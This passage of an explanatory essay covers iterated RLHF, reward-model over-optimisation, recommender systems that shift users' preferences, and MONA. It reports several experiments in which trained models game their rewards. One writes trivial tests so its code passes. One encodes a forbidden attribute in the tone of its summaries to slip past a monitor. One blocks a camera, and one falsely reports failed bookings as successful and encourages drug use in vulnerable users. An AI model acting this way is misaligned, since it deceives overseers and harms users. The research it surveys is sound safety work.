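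Retraining still limited the damage. If the developers had stayed with the reward model from the first row, which gives three points per paragraph, the policy would have kept adding paragraphs until the drift penalty stopped it. A more flexible reward model, one that could also give points for y², would have done better than either. Correct labels for answers of two different lengths would be enough for it to fit the whole curve, and the policy would stop at two paragraphs.

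### The term that standard training leaves out

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, work out what the usual training step ignores. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the policy's average score minus the drift penalty, and L(θ, φ) is the reward model's loss on the policy's answers. Retraining picks the φ with the lowest loss, which depends on the policy, so it can be written φ*(θ). A policy that took retraining into account would maximise

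F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ))

A small change in θ affects F in two ways. It changes the answers, and through them it changes the reward model that scores the answers. By the chain rule,

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ)

The first term is the usual policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. Standard iterated training omits the second, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering term.

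It remains to find dφ*/dθ, the change in the retrained reward model. The slope of the loss, ∂L/∂φ, is zero at the lowest point, and it must still be zero after the policy changes and retraining finishes. The shift in the slope due to the new answers therefore has to cancel the shift due to the new parameters, which gives

dφ*/dθ = −(∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂φ∂θ

In the example, the score is wy. The usual gradient is w, or 4 − y, which reaches zero at four paragraphs. Each extra paragraph also lowers w by 1, which lowers the score by y, so the steering term is −y. The full gradient is therefore 4 − 2y, which reaches zero at two paragraphs, the best length.

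The full gradient finds the best length here because the retrained reward model always scores the current answers correctly. In general, F is the score after retraining, not the goal, so whether to give a policy the missing term is a separate question.

### Why the term lowers overrated answers

The steering term can also be divided among individual answers. Each answer's effective reward is its score plus the effect that training on it would have on the policy's average score. Gauthier and colleagues simplify this for large models by considering only how training on an answer changes that answer's own score.

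Suppose the reward model gives an answer a score r, its true value is U, and training minimises half the squared error, ½(r − U)². One training step of size η changes the score by about

−η(r − U)g

where g measures how easily the answer's score shifts when the parameters change, and is never negative. The score falls if the answer is overrated and rises if it is underrated. The simplified correction adds −γ(r − U)g to the score, where γ sets its strength.

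For example, take γ = 0.1 and g = 4. An answer with a score of 5 and a true value of 3 drops to 5 − 0.1 × 2 × 4 = 4.2. An answer whose score and true value are both 4.5 stays at 4.5 and now ranks first. Gauthier and colleagues call training with this correction foresighted policy optimisation. When people compare pairs of answers, the model's overconfidence replaces r − U. If the model predicts that one answer will win 90% of the time and people choose it 60% of the time, the overconfidence is 0.3.

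Unlike the simplified term, the exact term lowers an overrated answer's score only if raising that score would tend to raise the policy's average score too. This is true on average, but individual answers can be exceptions, and the exact term would then raise an overrated answer's score even further.

The simplified correction also requires the true value of each answer, and a developer who had those values could train on them directly. Gauthier and colleagues therefore offer a "lookahead" version, which estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If an answer's score has just fallen from 5 to 4.6, the method treats the answer as still overrated and lowers the score further.

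### When training collapsed

Gauthier and colleagues call it "alignment collapse" when the policy exploits the reward model's errors during training and the resulting data reinforce those errors. They looked for it in three experiments.

In the simplest case, each output is a list of 50 numbers. The best output has 2 in the first three places and 0 in the rest, and its true value is 10. The reward model is a weighted sum of the 50 numbers. Its weights start near 1 for the three useful numbers and at small random values for the other 47, and it updates only on the latest output. Over 300 rounds, the standard policy put more and more into the useless numbers and the true value of its output dropped, while the corrected policy came close to the best output.

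They also prove what happens in an idealised version where the policy responds fully to the reward model in every round. The policy's output is then always proportional to the reward model's weights, so training on that output scales all the weights up or down together. An accurate label scores the output as a whole and doesn't show which part of it is useless, so the useless weights never shrink relative to the others. With the experiment's settings and typical starting weights, the policy settles at a true value of about 4 out of 10, whereas scaling the same output down would have given about 6.

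The second experiment used small neural networks as reward models and outputs of ten numbers. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 training steps and the reward model received five new outputs, with a memory of the last 50. Standard training first moved towards the best output and then drifted away, while the corrected version ended close to it in repeated runs. Gauthier and colleagues then varied the conditions for standard training:

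- A reward model with two layers of 32 units ended far from the best output. Two layers of 256 units largely removed the collapse.
- Lengthening the small model's memory from one output to 500 did not reliably help.
- Keeping every output since the start, which comes to 20,000 by the end, let even the small model guide the policy close to the best output.

So standard training does not always collapse, and ordinary remedies worked in this setting without any steering term. But training on all past answers does not fix a reward model that can't represent the goal at all. In the paragraph example, a reward model trained on equal numbers of answers with one, two, three and four paragraphs would give two-thirds of a point per paragraph. That would push the policy past four paragraphs, whereas a reward model trained only on the latest answers would have let it stop there.

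### The test with a language model

The third experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, for 500 rounds with one prompt each. In every round, the policy wrote eight short answers and learned to imitate the one with the highest score, with or without the correction. A frozen copy of the starting model supplied the reward model's labels. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the finished policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

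| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true values, against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction, against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first result looks strong, but some of the gain may come from the corrected version's extra access to the label source. Standard training used that source only to train the reward model, while the corrected version also queried it about all eight candidates before choosing one.

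The labels are also a poor stand-in for human judgement. The "true" value of an answer was the probability the frozen starting model assigned to it. Correcting towards that value favours text the starting model would have written, so the correction may work partly as a second drift penalty. The correction also seems to have made the policy evasive. Asked what percentage of the brain people use, the policy replied that it couldn't provide that information, and it failed to name the United Arab Emirates from a plain description. The judge was instructed to penalise confident falsehoods, which makes such refusals a fairly safe way to win.

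The lookahead version is the fairer test because it chose answers without consulting the label source. Its estimate of the reward model's overconfidence had the right sign about 93% of the time and changed the choice of answer in 45% of rounds. But the lookahead version's advantage over standard training is small, comes from a single training run, and would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. The experiment also compares only finished models, so it doesn't show that standard training collapsed.

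### What the derivation assumes

The formula for the steering term requires a loss that is strongly convex in the reward model's parameters, meaning it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. Neural networks don't generally have such a loss. Gauthier and colleagues checked 81 moments during training of the small networks, and the loss curved downwards in at least one direction every time. The exact and simplified corrections still pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 would be perfect agreement). This supports the simplification more than the theory, because the exact formula describes retraining only if the reward model has reached a lowest point.

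The derivation also requires separate timescales, meaning that the reward model must come close to its new optimum before the policy moves again. In the Llama experiment, both models took one step for every four prompts, so the reward model could not get close to its new optimum first.

Finally, the labels must be accurate. The correction pulls the score towards the labels, so an answer counts as overrated only if the reward model scores it higher than the labellers do. The correction can't fix a mistake that the labellers share with the reward model.

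### Evidence that retraining helps

Retraining has mostly helped in other experiments. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a small language model as the policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of people. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had drifted far enough from the original model. After four rounds, with the policy restarting from the original model each time, the gold score stayed positive at the same distance. The gap between the proxy and gold scores also shrank from round to round but never closed, and for most methods the gains faded after the third round.

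Retraining a reward model may not require new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat over-optimisation as a mismatch between the answers a reward model learned from and those it now scores. They retrain it on the old comparisons but give more weight to pairs of answers that the policy has become more likely to write. If the policy has become three times as likely to write one answer in a pair and twice as likely to write the other, that pair counts six times as much.

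On a summarisation task, a model with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard training, as scored by the gold model. Retraining the reward model once raised this win rate to 71.4%, and retraining it again raised it to 73.6%. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 64.9% to 79.8%.

The reweighting probably explains only part of the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues also changed the drift penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, about two-thirds of the way to the full method's 71.7%. Because extreme weights make estimates unstable, they also made the weights nearly equal. A pair that should count a million times as much as another counts at most 1.4% more, so the correction they tested is much weaker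 than the one the theory supports.

Retraining after every batch can save a great deal of labelling. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a model with 9 billion parameters on simulated human choices. Their best method, which updated both models after every 64 comparisons, needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a policy whose reward model had learned from 200,000 comparisons of the original model's answers. (Their forecast of a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons is an extrapolation.)

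But they also report that earlier methods of this kind improve for a while and then "tank". They prevent this by adding a small positive amount to the training signal of every answer. Without it, an answer with a 60% chance of being preferred gets a signal of +0.1 and the other answer gets −0.1. Adding 0.02, say, would make these +0.12 and −0.08. This avoided the drop without reducing performance, unlike lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy. The remedy doesn't account for the policy's effect on the next reward model, so this kind of failure may have a different cause from the one Gauthier and colleagues describe.

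### What decides between benefit and collapse

The mixed results make sense if retraining helps when the new data can correct the errors the policy is exploiting. That depends first on whether the reward model can represent the correction. The small networks that collapsed were too simple for the goal, and Wolf and colleagues likewise got better results with a reward model of 160 million parameters than with one of 70 million. A single score may also be too simple. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) argue in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* that it leaves out some aspects of quality, and that a policy trained for a long time then exploits whichever aspect the score is most sensitive to.

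Wolf and colleagues got the best results by pooling the comparisons from every round. Results were worse when they used only the latest round, or a sample of the same size drawn from all rounds. This agrees with the small-network experiment, where only a complete memory prevented collapse. A reward model that is still trained on old comparisons is less likely to go back to giving high scores to a kind of answer the policy has abandoned.

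The policy, by contrast, does better when each round restarts from the original model. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, over-optimised policies rarely recovered, and the average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting removes the policy's faulty behaviour, while the comparisons that exposed it stay in the reward model's training data. But each restart also discards any useful training the policy had.

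Developers can also choose which answers to label. For each prompt, Asghari and colleagues had the policy write 16 answers, then requested a comparison of the pair on which 100 versions of the reward model disagreed most. This directs labels to answers the reward model is unsure about, which may not be the ones the policy favours. In the paragraph example, the reward model scores current answers perfectly, so checking it on them would never reveal a problem, but labels for slightly longer answers would reveal it immediately.

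The source of the labels limits what retraining can achieve. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) retrains a reward model on the policy's answers without any new outside judgements. It labels an answer good if the model scores it above its own estimate of the average for that prompt, and bad otherwise. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and policies trained with the improved model also did slightly better. However, the method can only build on what the reward model already gets mostly right. If the model overrates flattery, flattering answers will score above the average and retraining will push their scores higher.

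Fresh human labels avoid that circularity, but people also make systematic mistakes, and none of these experiments had people judge new answers during training. Suppose people overvalue long answers and rate y paragraphs at 6y − y² when the true value is still 4y − y². With the simple reward model, standard training would settle at six paragraphs, with a true value of −12. Including the steering term would reduce the length to three paragraphs, which people rate highest but is still one paragraph too long.

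## Whether planning further ahead helps or invites manipulation

A greedy learner ignores how its choices affect later payoffs. Those effects can be large, since repeating F instead of alternating it with S loses 0.2 per round. This is a reason to train a learner on its later payoffs as well as its current one, provided the later payoffs measure what the designers want. In the case of F and S, they do by assumption. When the payoff is a proxy, a learner can raise later payoffs either by serving the goal better or by changing things so that the same service scores higher. Training on later payoffs rewards both equally, so a recommender trained this way is rewarded for making its users easier to please.

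### A round spent lowering standards

Suppose a listener rates the music in every round, and the service uses the rating as a proxy for enjoyment. Normally both are 0.6. The service can also play dreadful music for one round, which reduces both to 0.4 in that round and permanently lowers the listener's standards. Afterwards the listener rates the usual songs 0.7 because they expect less, but their enjoyment is only 0.5 because they no longer pay much attention.

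Lowering the listener's standards loses 0.2 of rating once and gains 0.1 in each later round. The greedy learner compares 0.4 with 0.6 and declines. A planner that counts n later rounds gains 0.1n − 0.2, so it breaks even at two later rounds and accepts from three onwards. (A planner that counts every later round, but multiplies the weight by δ for each round of delay, accepts if δ is above 2/3.)

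| Over 100 rounds | Total rating | Total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the standards alone | 60 | 60 |
| Lower them in round 1 | 69.7 | 49.9 |

Calculated from ratings, complete policy regret is zero for the service that lowers the listener's standards and 9.7 for the one that doesn't.

### Incentives that designers meant to leave out

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that training a learner only on the current round's payoff, a natural precaution, can fail to stop it from improving its results by changing the data it will meet later. For example, a news service might drive away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

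In one test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting pays 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's payoff by 1. Always defecting therefore averages −0.5 per round, and always cooperating averages 0. A learner that trains only on its current payoff should defect, and simple learners did.

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a method for tuning a learner's settings. Several learners train side by side, and copies of the best fifth periodically replace the worst fifth. In large populations the learners often cooperated, although each one still trained only on its current reward. A learner that has been cooperating tends to have a higher reward when the learners are compared, so it gets copied. Selection therefore favours actions for their later effects, which the training had left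 out.

Cooperating here resembles resting F, since both lose a little now and gain more later. Krueger and colleagues count cooperating as a failure because they wanted a learner that would not exploit its influence on the future.

This can also happen without selection. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past payoffs, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even when it gave no weight to later rewards. It usually repeated its last move, so most of its evidence about cooperating came from rounds that followed cooperation, when payoffs are higher.

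Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Population-based training helped the recommender predict clicks accurately sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. They built this drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that selection can increase it.

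### Whose judgement counts

In the music example, enjoyment determines which policy is better. With real people, it may be unclear what standard to use, because a change in what someone wants also changes how they judge that change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person as having several possible states of mind. Each state has its own payoffs for the system's actions, and those actions can change which state the person is in.

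In one example, a recommender can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Before he is converted, Bob values the first conspiracy video at −100, but afterwards he values each further one at +100. A system that maximises Bob's payoffs as he experiences them will convert him if it plans for at least three rounds.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for settings where a person can move from one state of mind to another but not back. If the person's average payoff after the change can exceed the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. In the music example, the average is 0.7 after the change and 0.6 without it.

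A longer horizon can also remove an incentive to influence people. Clickbait gets more engagement today but makes users trust later recommendations less. A system that considers only the current round picks clickbait every time, while one that counts the later loss of engagement does not. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. No horizon is safe in every setting. A longer one makes more kinds of influence possible and gives slow ones time to work, but it also takes delayed harm into account if that harm eventually lowers the payoff.

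Carroll and colleagues also compare eight objectives that a system could maximise, and find a weakness in each.

| Objective | Judgement that counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's judgement in each round as it happens | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final | The judgement the person ends up with, applied to every round | Ignores any earlier objection to the change |
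| Initial | The judgement the person started with, applied to every round | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The judgements the person would have formed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time | The judgement in each round, with influence on preferences forbidden | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic | The judgement in the current round only | Allows quick influence such as clickbait |
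| Privileged | One judgement that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every judgement the person could come to hold | Often allows only inaction |

A system that uses the person's initial judgement can't gain by changing how the person judges it, but it can still serve them badly. In a case Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. The system will make him a poet and keep him one, even though he then rates each round at −10. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him that way.

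The last objective in the table allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. This protects Bob, but only because the system may do nothing.

Payoffs alone don't determine which influence is acceptable. A therapist who helps a perfectionist lower their standards may cause some discomfort once and greater satisfaction every week afterwards. The ratings could match the music example, with 0.2 lost once and 0.1 gained in each later round, yet most people would welcome the change. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by retelling Bob's story with the same numbers so that the influence seems desirable. If they are right, designers have to make a moral judgement about influence whatever horizon they choose.

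### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A learner that ignores the future loses the benefits of planning along with the dangers. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep some of the benefits. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The learner trains on one step at a time, but the reward for each step includes an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later:

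reward for a step = immediate payoff + approval

The approval has to come from the overseer's prediction and must not depend on what actually happens after the step.

For example, suppose the overseer of a choice between F and S knows that F recovers, and adds 0.3 of approval to the score of any action that leaves F rested. Straight after F, playing S scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, which beats the 0.5 from repeating F. Once F is rested, playing F scores 1, which beats the 0.7 from S. A learner that greedily maximises this score therefore alternates between them. Any approval between 0.1 and 0.6 has the same effect, so the overseer's estimate can be rough.

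In the music example, an overseer who sees no point in playing dreadful music doesn't approve of it, so the learner doesn't play it. The overseer doesn't need to know that the music would lower the listener's standards. But an overseer who approves of whatever will raise later ratings could bring the manipulation back.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains on later rewards too. Two of the settings had two steps each and used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both methods received the same rewards at each step.

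In the coding test, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, and the reward for the program depended mainly on how many of them it passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list already in order, so a program that returned the list unchanged passed. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA models got lower measured rewards but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

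In the loan test, the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the "right" decision and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

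The model given ordinary training exceeded that limit by encoding nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with concern, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. When the experimenters swapped the nationalities, the model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and the swap did not change its score.

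The third setting was a small grid in which the learner was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but a learner that first blocks the camera with one box can push both boxes in and be rewarded twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports final figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Ordinary training led to camera-blocking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. MONA also eliminated camera-blocking in a learner that initially blocked the camera every time.

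These results support the claim that cutting off later rewards removes the incentive to prepare a trick in one step and be rewarded for it in the next. They provide less evidence about the value of approval. In one run of the loan test, the experimenters accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results hardly changed. The coding test is somewhat artificial, because the experimenters told the model to program badly so that training would have something to improve.

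MONA can't prevent tricks that need only one step. A coding model could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. MONA also restricts the learner to plans whose value the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues mention move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its match against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. A learner that depended on those experts' approval would probably not have found it. Partly because of this restriction, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

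The approval in the grid test came from a correct solution the experimenters had already computed, which real overseers won't have. Heath replaced that solution with two small models that learned to predict whether a move belonged to the intended behaviour or to the trick. In the best run the learner never blocked the camera, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, as Heath accepts, because a learner that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original experiment, so with longer training the learner might complete the task more often or start blocking the camera.

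### Who supplies the update

Gauthier and colleagues found that foresight reduced a policy's exploitation of its reward model. The MONA results seem to contradict this, since longer-sighted training caused the exploitation in those experiments and short-sighted training prevented it.

The likely explanation is the source of the judgements that update the payoff. Gauthier and colleagues took their labels from a fixed source that the policy could not influence. Retraining would tend to lower an inflated score, so a policy that looked ahead had less reason to produce answers with such scores. A listener whose standards have dropped keeps giving the inflated rating, so looking ahead makes the exploitation more attractive.

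The simplified correction from Gauthier and colleagues' paper penalises a flawed answer when the labels are accurate, but can reward it when the answer misleads the labellers. In the earlier example with accurate labels, the correction cut an overrated answer's score from 5 to 4.2, so an honest answer with a score of 4.5 won. Now suppose the flawed answer persuades the labellers that it is worth 6. Retraining will raise its score, so with the same settings the correction adds 0.1 × (6 − 5) × 4 = 0.4, and the flawed answer wins by 5.4 to 4.5. The general formula they derive also gives a bonus to outputs that push the reward model towards overrating them.

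Labels can be wrong even when the policy has no effect on them. Labellers with a fixed bias towards long answers will train a policy to write too much, but the policy can't make that bias worse. If the policy can change the labellers' judgement, it may get more reward later by giving up some now to change it.

This explanation fits the examples of clickbait and Bob. Users who feel cheated by clickbait engage less later, so later engagement reflects the harm, and counting it discourages clickbait. Bob's later ratings come from the person the system has turned him into, so counting them rewards the system for changing him.

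A variant of the loan experiment comes closest to a direct test, because it changed only the source of approval and still trained the learner on one step at a time. Instead of having a language model rate each summary, Farquhar and colleagues had a separate, frozen model make a decision from the summary, and used the outcome of that decision as the approval. The summary's tone could sway the decision, and the learner soon began hiding nationality in the tone again.

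Short-sighted training also doesn't prevent manipulation when manipulative output can win approval immediately. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on simulated users' approval and disapproval of its latest version. When a booking tool failed without the user's knowledge, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In single-reply therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who rewarded agreement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, it learned to recognise them and treated the others normally.

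Retraining on fresh judgements failed here because those judgements favoured the harmful replies. In most of these cases the model exploited a weakness the users already had. A test in which it gave advice is closer to the music example. The model learned to nudge undecided users into a harmful action. The simulation then made that action enjoyable, which could raise the users' later ratings. Williams and colleagues accept that this set-up is unrealistic.

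The explanation is still an inference from separate experiments with different models and tasks. None of these papers runs a proper test, which would train the same policy with a short and a long horizon, using labels it can influence and labels it can't, and compare all four combinations.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is a short horizon. A planner that counts just one later round would not lower the listener's standards, because it would lose 0.2 to gain 0.1. It would still alternate F and S, because the benefit of resting F comes in the next round. But if F took five rounds to recover, the planner would need a longer horizon to count that benefit, and the longer horizon would also make lowering the standards worthwhile.

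The camera experiment had a similar range of suitable horizons. Learners with long horizons found the trick, while learners with noisy approval needed a horizon of more than one step to complete the task. A designer who doesn't know the trick can't tell where the safe range ends.

Designers could also limit how often they use the proxy, but the kind of limit matters. If the service trains on a random quarter of the ratings, the expected loss and the expected gain are both divided by four, so lowering the standards still produces a net gain after more than two later rounds. Using each listener's ratings for only three rounds in a row and then moving to a new listener would work better. At most two later ratings would then count, and the gain from them could at most offset the loss.

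Krueger and colleagues tested a similar method called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of an environment so that one learner's influence benefits the next learner instead. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of simple learners in most conditions, but it didn't work in the news simulation. Rotation also requires a supply of listeners whose standards the service hasn't already lowered.

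Independent measurement deals with the cause more directly, because it changes who supplies the judgement. Suppose the service can measure enjoyment in a way that doesn't depend on the listener's standards. It gives this measure a weight of w and the rating a weight of 1 − w. Lowering the standards then changes the payoff in each later round by

0.1(1 − w) − 0.1w = 0.1(1 − 2w)

At w = 0.25 the gain is 0.05 per round, so the manipulation produces a net gain only after more than four later rounds. At w = 0.5 or more it never does, however far ahead the service plans. But such measurements are expensive, and like any other proxy they can become less reliable once the service optimises for them. Heath makes a similar point about learned overseers, which are also proxies and make mistakes that can be exploited.

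Designers can instead penalise influence. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compare how much users value the items they choose with how much they would have valued them if their tastes had developed naturally. They approximate natural development with the tastes users would form if recommendations were random. In the music example, the listener now rates the usual songs at 0.7 but would have rated them at 0.6. A penalty equal to this difference cancels the gain in every later round and leaves only the initial loss of 0.2.

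In the simulation, a recommender with a long horizon scored 35% worse on this measure than a short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. The last comparison is partly circular, because the penalty trains the recommender to do well on the measure. The simulation does show that a short horizon alone didn't prevent the shifts.

The main drawback of a penalty is that it can also discourage good influence. A listener who learns to love jazz through the service may rate it 0.1 higher and enjoy it 0.1 more, and the service would receive the same penalty as if it had lowered that listener's standards. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing the incentive to change people's preferences is different from adding an incentive to preserve them. An incentive to preserve preferences could discourage a system from presenting a good argument that would change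 someone's mind.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a looser rule that allows some influence but limits how far and how fast a system may shift preferences, relative to what would happen under a baseline policy. Designers still have to choose the baseline, and the right choice depends on people's culture and stage of development. If the rule limited only the speed, the service could lower the listener's standards a little at a time. Limiting the total shift reduces the damage but doesn't remove the incentive. If a shift half as large loses 0.1 once and gains 0.05 in each later round, the service still gains overall when more than two rounds follow, so it will shift preferences as far as the limit allows.
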